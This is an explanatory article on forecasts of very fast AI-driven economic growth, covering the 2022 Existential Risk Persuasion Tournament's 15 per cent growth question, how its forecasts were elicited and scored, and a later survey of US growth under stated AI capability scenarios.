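# Forecasts of very fast AI-driven economic growth and their use in cost-benefit estimates

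## What 15 per cent growth means and where the 25 per cent figure comes from

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions from people, ran a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes and of advances in AI. They also estimated the probability that world economic output would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year by 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent among AI domain experts, whom the institute chose for their knowledge of AI, and 2.75 per cent among superforecasters, who have a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives both medians.

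The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of nine. This matters outside the tournament because *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) treats both as estimates of the chance that AI transforms the economy, and uses them to work out the value of scientific progress. World economic growth has not come close to 15 per cent in any year on record.

### Growth and doubling times

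Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Part of any rise usually comes from higher prices, and real growth is what remains after statisticians remove inflation. For example, if the value of output rises by 5 per cent while prices rise by 3 per cent, real GDP has grown by about 1.9 per cent. Gross world product is the total for all countries, and the tournament question was about its real value.

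Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes earlier growth. At a constant yearly rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Real growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 | 122 |
| 3 per cent | 23 | 134 |
| 15 per cent | 5 | 405 |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 | 619 |
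| 30 per cent | 2.6 | 1,379 |

The last column assumes that the pace holds for a decade, but the tournament question requires only a single year. One year of growth at 15 per cent equals almost five years at 3 per cent. If growth then fell back to 3 per cent for good, the world would stay about 12 per cent richer than it would have been without the fast year, which puts it roughly four years ahead. Economists call this a level effect, meaning a lasting rise in income that leaves the later growth rate unchanged.

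### The historical record

Output per person in the countries with the highest incomes and most advanced technology has grown steadily since 1900, by about 2 per cent a year, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. World output has grown somewhat faster, because population has risen and poorer countries have been catching up. It has grown by an average of about 3 per cent a year since 1900, according to Davidson's blog post on the study, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

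Recent figures are close to that average. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) puts world growth at 3.7 per cent a year for 2000 to 2019 and about 3.4 per cent for 2024 and 2025. Its October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 per cent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Most of the large departures from the average this century have been downward. The chart in Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* shows growth dropping to about zero in 2009 and below zero in 2020, then rebounding sharply in 2021.

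Over a much longer span, growth has sped up. By the estimates that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise therefore took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Extending that pattern gives growth of 30 per cent within a few decades. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a simple curve to the data back to 10,000 BCE. On that curve world output becomes infinite by 2047, which is impossible, so the curve must stop holding before then. Extending the record since 1900 instead gives continued growth of about 2 per cent per person in frontier countries until 2100. Davidson puts some weight on both records, favouring the recent one for the near future and giving the long one increasing weight for later dates. The data behind the steady 2 per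 cent are much better than the figures for the distant past, which are rough reconstructions.

Single countries have grown far faster than the world. China's economy grew by about 15 per cent in 1984 and about 14 per cent in 2007, according to its official statistics. A poor country can grow this fast for a while because it can buy machines and copy methods that richer countries already have, but the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. Even an economy with a fifth of world output would add only 3 percentage points to world growth if it grew by 15 per cent.

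Recoveries can also produce very high growth rates. At the end of the 1940s, West German output grew by more than 15 per cent a year, by historians' estimates, while still below its pre-war level. The tournament's organisers worded their question so that a rebound alone would not count. World output in some year has to exceed 115 per cent of the highest total for any earlier full year. If output fell from 100 to 80 in a disaster and returned to 100 the next year, it would have grown by 25 per cent, but the answer to the question would still be no. For a yes, output would have to rise from 80 to above 115, an increase of almost 44 per cent.

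### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Most of the interest in such rates comes from the debate about when and how much AI will change the world. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. During the Industrial Revolution, world growth rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.1 per cent a year to roughly 1 per cent. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same tenfold rise to today's growth of 2 to 3 per cent and used the resulting range, 20 to 30 per cent, to define transformative AI.

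Davidson took the top of the range and defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30 per cent threshold and requires output to exceed 130 per cent of its earlier maximum, which again rules out rebounds. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had been answering a question with nearly the same wording since August 2020. Economists sometimes use the term in a stronger sense, to mean growth whose rate itself rises without limit.

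The 15 per cent threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. It is about five times the recent world growth rate, while Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is about ten times that rate, so a forecast of a 15 per cent year is not a forecast of explosive growth. The institute also used 15 per cent growth to define transformative AI in a survey after the tournament. A probability of "transformative AI" can therefore refer to quite different events, depending on which definition the forecaster used.

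A growth rate is a practical marker because statistical agencies publish it and nobody has to judge whether a machine is really intelligent. It also lets economists contribute to a question they might otherwise leave to computer scientists. Davidson did the study for this reason. Strong economic grounds for expecting growth of about 3 per cent a year until 2100 would also be grounds for ruling out transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, this century. Davidson found no such grounds and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

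The disadvantage is that very capable AI might arrive without growth on this scale. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, exists. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was about 75 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with their 2.75 per cent for a year of 15 per cent growth unless they thought such AI would most likely leave world growth well below the threshold. GDP can also miss part of the value of new kinds of product, and Erdil and Besiroglu specify statistics that include new products and sample often enough to keep up.

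Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), which is about the first year of growth above 30 per cent, had a central estimate of 2055 from 114 forecasters. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, which is about the fastest single year of this century, had a central estimate of 11.3 per cent from 52 forecasters. These estimates are inconsistent, because if there is a 50 per cent chance of a year above 30 per cent by 2055, the central estimate for the century's fastest year cannot be 11 per cent. Probably few people had considered both questions together. Neither the date nor the percentage deserves much trust as a precise figure.

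### What the 25 and 2.75 per cent leave open

Neither number is a forecast of sustained growth. If the world grew at 3 per cent in every year but one until 2100, and at 15 per cent in the remaining year, average growth over the whole period would be about 3.2 per cent. A forecaster can therefore expect both a 15 per cent year and an ordinary long-run average. In another survey, which Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that average growth per person up to 2100 would stay below 5 per cent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AI experts' view, because the organisers asked about average growth and not about a single extreme year. Someone who expects one year at 15 per cent probably expects several, since a technology that could produce such a year would still exist the year after, but nothing in the question put to the AI experts requires this.

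The forecast gives no date within the century either. A boom in either 2031 or 2099 would make the answer yes. The timing matters considerably when weighing a policy with benefits thirty years away, because a boom in 2031 would come before the benefits and one in 2099 long after them.

The question also does not mention AI, so growth from any cause would count, including a new source of energy or a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Clancy regards it as the tournament's best question for capturing belief in transformative AI. That is a reasonable choice, because people have proposed few other routes to such growth, but Clancy is still adding an assumption to the forecast. The assumption could also fail if AI changed work and daily life profoundly while measured growth reached only 8 or 10 per cent.

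Each median also leaves out how widely opinions differ. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so the other answers can be close to it or far from it. Five people who answer 20, 24, 25, 26 and 30 per cent have a median and an average of 25. Five who answer 1, 2, 25, 60 and 90 per cent have the same median, but their average is about 36. An analyst who needs one probability for a calculation would therefore get the same number from both groups by using the median, but different numbers by using the average.

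This example uses five because, in Hadshar's breakdown of answers from participants who also took the later survey, only five AI domain experts had answered the growth question, against 34 superforecasters. Hadshar reports in a companion post that about 30 AI domain experts gave the tournament a probability of an AI catastrophe. The median answer to the growth question across experts from all fields was 19 per cent, so the high figure is not entirely due to the small number of AI experts. But when the later survey repeated the growth question, 23 AI domain experts answered it and their median was 5 per cent. The superforecasters' figure barely changed, at 3 per cent. The 25 per cent is a real result of the tournament, but a change in who answered, and how, was enough to cut the AI experts' figure to a fifth.

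### How such a probability enters a cost-benefit estimate

An analyst can use a forecast of very fast growth in several ways, and a higher probability of such growth does not always raise the estimated value of a policy. The most obvious way is to multiply the value of the extra income by its probability and credit a policy with whatever it adds to that product. A higher probability then generally means a larger benefit at stake. Clancy instead gives less weight to benefits that lie further ahead, much as a discount rate would, because past trends no longer show what a policy will do if growth takes off. A higher probability then lowers the estimated value of slow-acting policies such as spending on science. A third approach applies when the technology that could make people many times richer might also kill them. The analyst estimates how large a chance of catastrophe the extra income could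 justify, which depends heavily on how much additional income is worth to people who are already rich.

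## How the 2022 tournament drew out the forecasts

Each of these uses starts from someone's estimate of a probability, and how people are asked affects their answers. Researchers call the process of obtaining these estimates elicitation. It includes the wording of the question, the information and discussion people get beforehand, the payment, and the method of combining the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in several ways how likely a year of 15 per cent growth was. The superforecasters' median probability stayed between 2.75 and 3.75 per cent, while the AI experts' median ranged from 5 to 25 per cent.

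### Who took part

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The organisers looked for people who had studied threats to humanity, formally or informally, and who could spare at least three hours a week. They offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate the participant was. 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, as well as people who studied existential risk in general, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

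The experts were not representative of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote these figures from the full report: about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, and worry about AI is common in the movement. Given the dropout rate, the experts who finished were probably unusually interested in the subject.

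It is also unclear how much the AI experts knew about building AI. The Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant dealt with only a small fraction of the others. The organisers had classified applicants by their publications and work history, which would admit many people who study AI but don't develop it.

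### Four rounds of forecasts

The institute asked 59 questions, many of them about several dates. Participants first answered alone, so the organisers had a record of each person's view before others could influence it. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. In the third round, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised their answers again. Finally, participants saw the forecasts and arguments of the other teams and could update once more. Clancy, who describes these rounds, uses the medians from the last one.

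The teams wrote joint summaries of their arguments, known as rationales, but every forecast remained one person's own number.

Clancy writes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than people spend on an ordinary survey. They still had little time for each question. According to McCluskey, the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged everyone to attempt more. Someone who spent 40 hours on 15 questions had less than three hours for each, including the reading and the debates. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. With the work divided this way, some questions, including the one on growth, got only a handful of answers from the relevant experts.

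### Paying for answers about 2100

For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute promised prizes for accuracy, which it can award once the outcomes are known. If such a prize is well designed, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. A common rule charges a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. Someone who believes 25 per cent but reports 3 per cent raises their expected penalty from about 0.19 to about 0.24. Statisticians call a rule that favours honest reports in this way a proper scoring rule.

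Such a rule is no use for a question about 2100, because hardly anyone in the tournament will be alive to collect a reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and early signs of how things will turn out are hard to find.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored higher the closer their predictions came to the others' actual answers. The institute also tried paying bonuses to participants who scored well and wrote persuasive rationales.

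The method assumes that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the outcome under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

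For the long-range questions, the tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what others would forecast. Analysts use the first number, but the score depended on the second. Suppose an AI expert believes the probability of an event is 25 per cent and expects the superforecasters' median to be 3 per cent. The expert's score depends on the accuracy of the 3 per cent prediction, and is the same whether they report an honest 25 per cent or a careless 40 per cent as their own forecast. The organisers therefore relied partly on participants' conscientiousness and on the prospect of having to defend a number to a team.

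### The growth question and its answers

The question was whether, by 2100, "the global real GDP in a year" would "ever exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". Because the comparison is with reported GDP, gains that the statistics missed would not count.

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. It repeated the growth question and added two about 2070. This time participants were not paid for accuracy and had no team discussion. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, early in the survey period. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports, with the number of people who answered in brackets. Its first row covers only those who also took the survey.

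| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year above 15 per cent by 2100, tournament | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| Year above 15 per cent by 2100, survey | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070, with the same growth threshold, survey | 3.75% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070, survey | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |

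The most likely explanation for the fall in the AI experts' median from 25 to 5 per cent is that the five people in the first row were not typical of the AI experts in the tournament. The median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Three of the five could have answered 25 per cent or above again, because a median of 5 per cent among 23 people requires only that 12 of them answered 5 per cent or less, and 18 of the 23 were not in the first row. The lack of payment and discussion may also have contributed, but those changes applied to the superforecasters too, and their median barely moved.

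Answers to related questions suggest how widely the forecasters behind such medians can disagree. The superforecasters' median probability for artificial general intelligence by 2070 was 13 per cent, yet about 26 per cent of them thought it at least as likely as not. On two questions, the spread of answers narrowed among superforecasters during the tournament and widened among AI experts. On the question about Bostrom affirming that such AI exists, the standard deviation fell by 42 per cent for superforecasters and roughly tripled for AI experts. On when an AI system would first pass a set of four demanding tests, it fell by 38 per cent for superforecasters and rose by 35 per cent for AI experts. Hadshar counts only five AI experts on the Bostrom question and nine on the other, so one or two people could have produced most of the rise.

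### What the teams argued

The rationales Hadshar summarises mainly concern how soon very capable AI will arrive. Participants who expected it early pointed to the language and image models of 2022, and to the possibility that adding computing power would be enough without new theory. Some noted that AI had recently reached milestones earlier than experts predicted.

The sceptics gave more reasons for their view. They argued that more computing power might not be enough, and that many tasks would have no training data because most human behaviour has never been digitised. One team compared the problem to driverless cars, where the first 90 per cent took about a tenth of the work. Others doubted that spending on the largest systems could keep rising as it had, or expected governments to intervene. Several teams cited the poor record of earlier forecasts, especially the inventor Ray Kurzweil's.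 War was cited as a reason for both slower and faster progress, since it could interrupt research or start an arms race. One team attributed its internal disagreement to the evidence its members chose, with some extrapolating from the previous year or two and others looking back over about 75 years of optimistic predictions.

Two arguments bear more directly on growth. One team, writing about the risk of extinction, guessed that AI needed another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, before it could contribute substantially to AI research. Hadshar quotes the team as expecting that contribution to start a feedback loop and soon lead to much faster economic growth. On the other side, McCluskey recalls sceptics arguing that whoever forecasts the largest effects from a new technology is usually wrong, citing technologies such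 as the internet, which had affected GDP less than people had predicted.

The internet argument probably explains more of the gap in the growth forecasts than all the arguments about timing. The groups disagreed about timing in the near term. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed by 2030 and 20.5 per cent by 2050, against 9 and 46 per cent among the AI experts. By 2100 the difference had nearly closed, at 75 and 87 per cent. A gap that small cannot produce a ninefold difference over growth by the same date, so most of the disagreement must be about how such AI would affect measured output once it existed.

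### How much the wording mattered

The superforecasters gave a higher probability to a year of 15 per cent growth by 2070 than by 2100. These probabilities are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

Differences between the samples explain little of the inconsistency. The main tournament's 2.75 per cent and the survey's 3.75 per cent come from different sets of people, but the survey also repeated the question about 2100, and the 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 3 per cent. Most of the difference therefore appears within one survey and one group. The AI experts were much more inconsistent, giving 15 per cent by 2070 and 5 per cent by 2100.

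The growth threshold was the same in both questions, so the definition doesn't explain the difference in answers either. Doubts about whether GDP captures the benefits of AI would have lowered both answers. But the question about 2070 introduced the event as "transformative AI", while the question about 2100 mentioned only GDP. Someone who reads the first question probably imagines an AI boom and asks how likely it is, while someone who reads the second may think of past growth rates, which are far lower. If respondents took the label to mean that AI had to cause the growth, their higher answer is even stranger, because they gave more probability to a narrower event.

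Medians can exaggerate this kind of inconsistency. If all 23 AI experts had answered consistently, their median for 2070 could not have exceeded their median for 2100, so at least one must have contradicted themselves. But one would be enough, because in a divided group a single person in the middle can move the median a long way. If 11 experts gave 5 per cent or less for both years, 11 gave 15 per cent or more for both, and the last gave 15 per cent for 2070 and 5 per cent for 2100, the medians would be exactly those in the table. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the superforecasters' medians moved in the same direction, but it is a reason not to read the jump from 5 to 15 as a tripling of the typical expert's estimate.

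The superforecasters' 13 per cent for artificial general intelligence is compatible with their 3.75 per cent for growth, because a world could meet the survey's definition of such AI without a year of 15 per cent growth. The survey defined it as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably deep transformation "in economic terms or otherwise". If every world with such growth also had AI of this kind, the medians would imply that the chance of the growth given the AI was about 29 per cent for the superforecasters and 75 per cent for the AI experts. Dividing one median by another is rough, but the difference is large. It again suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about the economics, since their estimates for the AI itself were closer, at 13 and 20 per cent.

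Several beliefs could explain the superforecasters' 29 per cent. AI that arrived in 2065 would have only five years to raise growth before the deadline. Shortages of energy, materials or factories could hold output back, as could regulation. Statisticians might also miss much of the value of what AI produces. The medians don't show which of these beliefs the forecasters held. The difference matters when valuing a policy, because a low growth forecast understates how much richer people become if GDP misses much of the gain, but not if an energy shortage limits the gain itself.

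Metaculus users have been far more optimistic about the same link. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters put the chance of a year of at least 30 per cent growth within 15 years of human-level AI at 58 per cent. The superforecasters' answers implied half that probability, even though their growth threshold was only half as high. On a related question, Metaculus users gave a 43 per cent chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050, which requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year. Users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect dramatic change may be more inclined to answer questions like these.

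The form of the answer can change what people seem to believe. The survey asked participants whether they agreed that artificial general intelligence would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. About 38 per cent of superforecasters agreed, but only 26 per cent had given it a probability of at least 50 per cent by 2070. Among all experts, the shares were 61 and 36 per cent. The two-year difference between the deadlines is unlikely to explain these gaps.

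The effect was much larger in a survey of the public, where estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting below its announcement, thought the format had affected the tournament less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this. The effect is probably small for the growth question anyway, because 2.75 per cent is about 1 in 36, which people can picture, while the public was estimating far smaller chances.

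Later surveys avoid part of the problem by describing an AI scenario first and asking for growth under that scenario.

### Why the debate changed few minds

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the two sides closer together, or at least show who had the better case, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs". Many participants blame the format. McCluskey thought the 59 questions spread the persuasion too thinly and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would move from human to superhuman ability. Others complained of slow comment threads, hastily written notes and large, mostly anonymous teams. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then.

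McCluskey's one clear success shows how slow this kind of persuasion can be. A teammate thought it was a deep mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the teammate came to think the problem might be solvable. But the teammate probably had several similar objections that the two never discussed.

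A better format might not have helped much, though. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a later project with 22 people chosen for their opposing views on the danger from AI. One side put the risk by 2100 at 25 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger believes they came to understand one another's arguments, but their views hardly changed. The project also included a search for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement. The best one found would be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 25-point gap.

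Both sides in that project gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Here too, they agreed about the technology but disagreed about its consequences. Karger suspects that they differ in general outlook, for example on how fragile the world is and how well institutions respond to trouble. The tournament results fit this, since people who rated the risk from AI as high tended to rate the risks from nuclear weapons and pandemics as high too. An opinion about how readily the world changes could affect a growth forecast in the same way, and no single argument about AI would change that opinion.

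Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, which is that participants were looking for support for what they already believed. If they had been adjusting their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, months of exposure to informed opponents should have moved them. People looking for support would be especially unlikely to move on distant questions, where nobody would live to see them proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was.

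The paper's evidence concerns risk, and applying it to growth takes some guesswork. But the growth question also has a distant deadline and no early test, so little constrained either the 2.75 or the 25 per cent estimate.

### What skill at predicting others can show

Reciprocal scoring was meant to provide some of that discipline, and it also let the organisers rank participants before the outcomes were known. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Hadshar compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with the rest. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median among the five best-scoring AI experts was 3 per cent, close to the 2.13 per cent for superforecasters as a whole.

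If people who are good at predicting others' views also tend to be accurate about the world, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers, and perhaps the lower growth forecast too. The experiment with reciprocal scoring provides some support for the link, as does evidence that good scorers are also better at short-range forecasting. Someone who badly misjudges what well-informed people think may also have missed some of their reasons.

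The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know each other's habits. Participants also had months to read each other's forecasts, so some of the difference may reflect how closely they paid attention to them.

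The method cannot detect a shared mistake. If all the superforecasters expected the others to say 3 per cent and said 3 per cent themselves, they would all score perfectly whether the right figure was 3 or 30. The experiment used questions that could be checked, and when such questions resolve quickly, forecasters who share a mistake eventually find out. Forecasts of growth by 2100 cannot yet be checked, so predicting the consensus accurately does not show that the consensus is right.

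Short-range accuracy has not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks.

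## Asking for growth under stated AI scenarios

A growth forecast combines two guesses, one about how capable AI will become and one about how that AI would affect the economy. The 2022 tournament's growth question collected only the combined answer. A conditional forecast separates the two. The organisers describe a level of AI capability, ask how likely it is, and then ask how fast the economy would grow if AI reached that level. They also ask for an unconditional forecast, which takes everything into account, and can then check whether the answers are consistent.

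For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists between October 2025 and February 2026 to forecast US growth under stated AI scenarios. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5 per cent if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030.

### Who answered

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Removing people who didn't meet the criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts, together 2.5 per cent of those contacted. Of the AI experts, 27 were from AI companies and 25 from policy research organisations. The survey was also completed by 38 of 54 superforecasters and 401 of 1,395 members of the public.

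With so few replies, the experts who answered may differ from those who didn't. The economists who replied were younger and more European than those invited. Of those who replied, 26 per cent had more than 20 years of experience, against 57 per cent of the invited group, and two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to economists whose experience level and continent were underrepresented. The largest weight was about 13 times the smallest. The weighting lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent and left the unconditional median at 2.5 per cent, which reduced the gap between them by a third.

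Weighting survey responses can correct for age or location but not for opinions about AI. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part points out that the researchers listed about 2,200 people at AI companies and only 30 responded. Perhaps the employees who saw the least effect from AI were more willing to take time off work for a survey. The opposite is also possible, since people with strong views about AI have more reason to spend a day writing them down.

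The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, for five to ten hours, while members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. Prizes of up to $500 rewarded the best written reasons, not the most accurate forecasts.

In the 2022 answers, the medians implied that a boom was more likely by 2070 than by 2100. Karger and colleagues tried to catch such inconsistencies by checking each person's numbers. For example, the scenario probabilities had to add to 100 per cent, and the unconditional forecast had to be compatible with the conditional ones. The researchers invited people whose answers failed a check to revise them, and removed some answers that still failed. The changes were small and mostly downward. The economists' median for 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent.

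### Three levels of AI in 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all software jobs of up to five days, robots can load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and automated researchers do years of work in months or even days.

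An AI system counts as having an ability only if it performs as reliably as a professional and costs no more than that professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, not how widely they are used. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep capable systems out of use.

Because progress could be fast in software and slow in robotics, participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best overall match. The economists' average probabilities were 38.6 per cent for slow progress, 47.4 per cent for moderate and 14.0 per cent for rapid. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 17 to 60 per cent for the slow scenario and from 7 to 20 per cent for the rapid one.

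### The growth forecasts

Participants forecast the average yearly growth of real US GDP over 2025 to 2029 and over 2045 to 2049. The table gives the median forecasts for the later period, and its last column gives the medians of participants' 10th and 90th percentiles. The AI experts' median 90th percentile under rapid progress was 9.3 per cent, which means half of them saw at least a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed that rate in this scenario.

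| Group | Average probability of rapid progress | Unconditional | If slow | If moderate | If rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

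Even the economists' 2.5 per cent is high compared with other forecasts. Karger and colleagues found nine forecasts for 2025 to 2029 from governments, banks and other institutions. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8 per cent, was higher than the economists'. Two institutions forecast 1.3 and 1.6 per cent for the late 2040s. The economists may therefore have already included up to a percentage point of extra growth from AI in their unconditional forecast.

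Growth of 3.5 per cent would be fast for a rich country, though the United States averaged about 4.1 per cent from 1951 to 1973. If growth climbed gradually to 3.5 per cent, the economy would be 25 per cent larger by 2050 than under the unconditional forecast.

When explaining why they expected so little growth from such capable AI, the economists most often said that technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 often cited scientific breakthroughs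 large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them thought that US GDP might stop being a useful measure, for instance if it left out economic activity in space.

### Combining the scenarios

The unconditional forecast should be close to the average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. For the economists in 2045 to 2049, the calculation is:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6 per cent

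This nearly matches the 2.5 per cent they gave directly. The superforecasters' figures are equally close, at 2.6 per cent by calculation and 2.5 given directly. The same calculation for the AI experts gives 3.7 per cent, but their unconditional median was 3.0.

The difference could arise even if every AI expert was consistent, because the weighted-average rule applies to expected values and participants gave medians. Someone who sees a small chance of enormous growth has an expected value well above their median. The median response to each question can also come from a different person. An analyst who needs the AI experts' expected growth would still do better to use 3.7 than 3.0, and even 3.7 is probably too low because the conditional forecasts are also medians.

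The calculation also shows why the unconditional forecast barely depends on how fast AI improves. The economists expect only 1.5 percentage points more growth in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises their forecast by 0.15 points.

### What the medians and the cap leave out

The chance of a boom depends on the high end of people's forecasts, which has little effect on the median. Bayesian Investor expected US growth to average 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11 per cent and a 90th percentile of 85 per cent. The superforecasters' median would have been the same if this forecast had been 3 per cent.

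Karger and colleagues also combined the answers in a way that keeps minority views. They fitted a bell curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and averaged the curves into what they call a pooled distribution. If one person in ten sees a 20 per cent chance of very fast growth and the other nine see none, the pooled probability is 2 per cent, while the median is zero. These are the pooled probabilities that growth would average more than 10 per cent a year:

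| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Economists as a group gave a 1 in 20 chance that growth would exceed 10 per cent in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly, even though their median forecast was 3.5 per cent.

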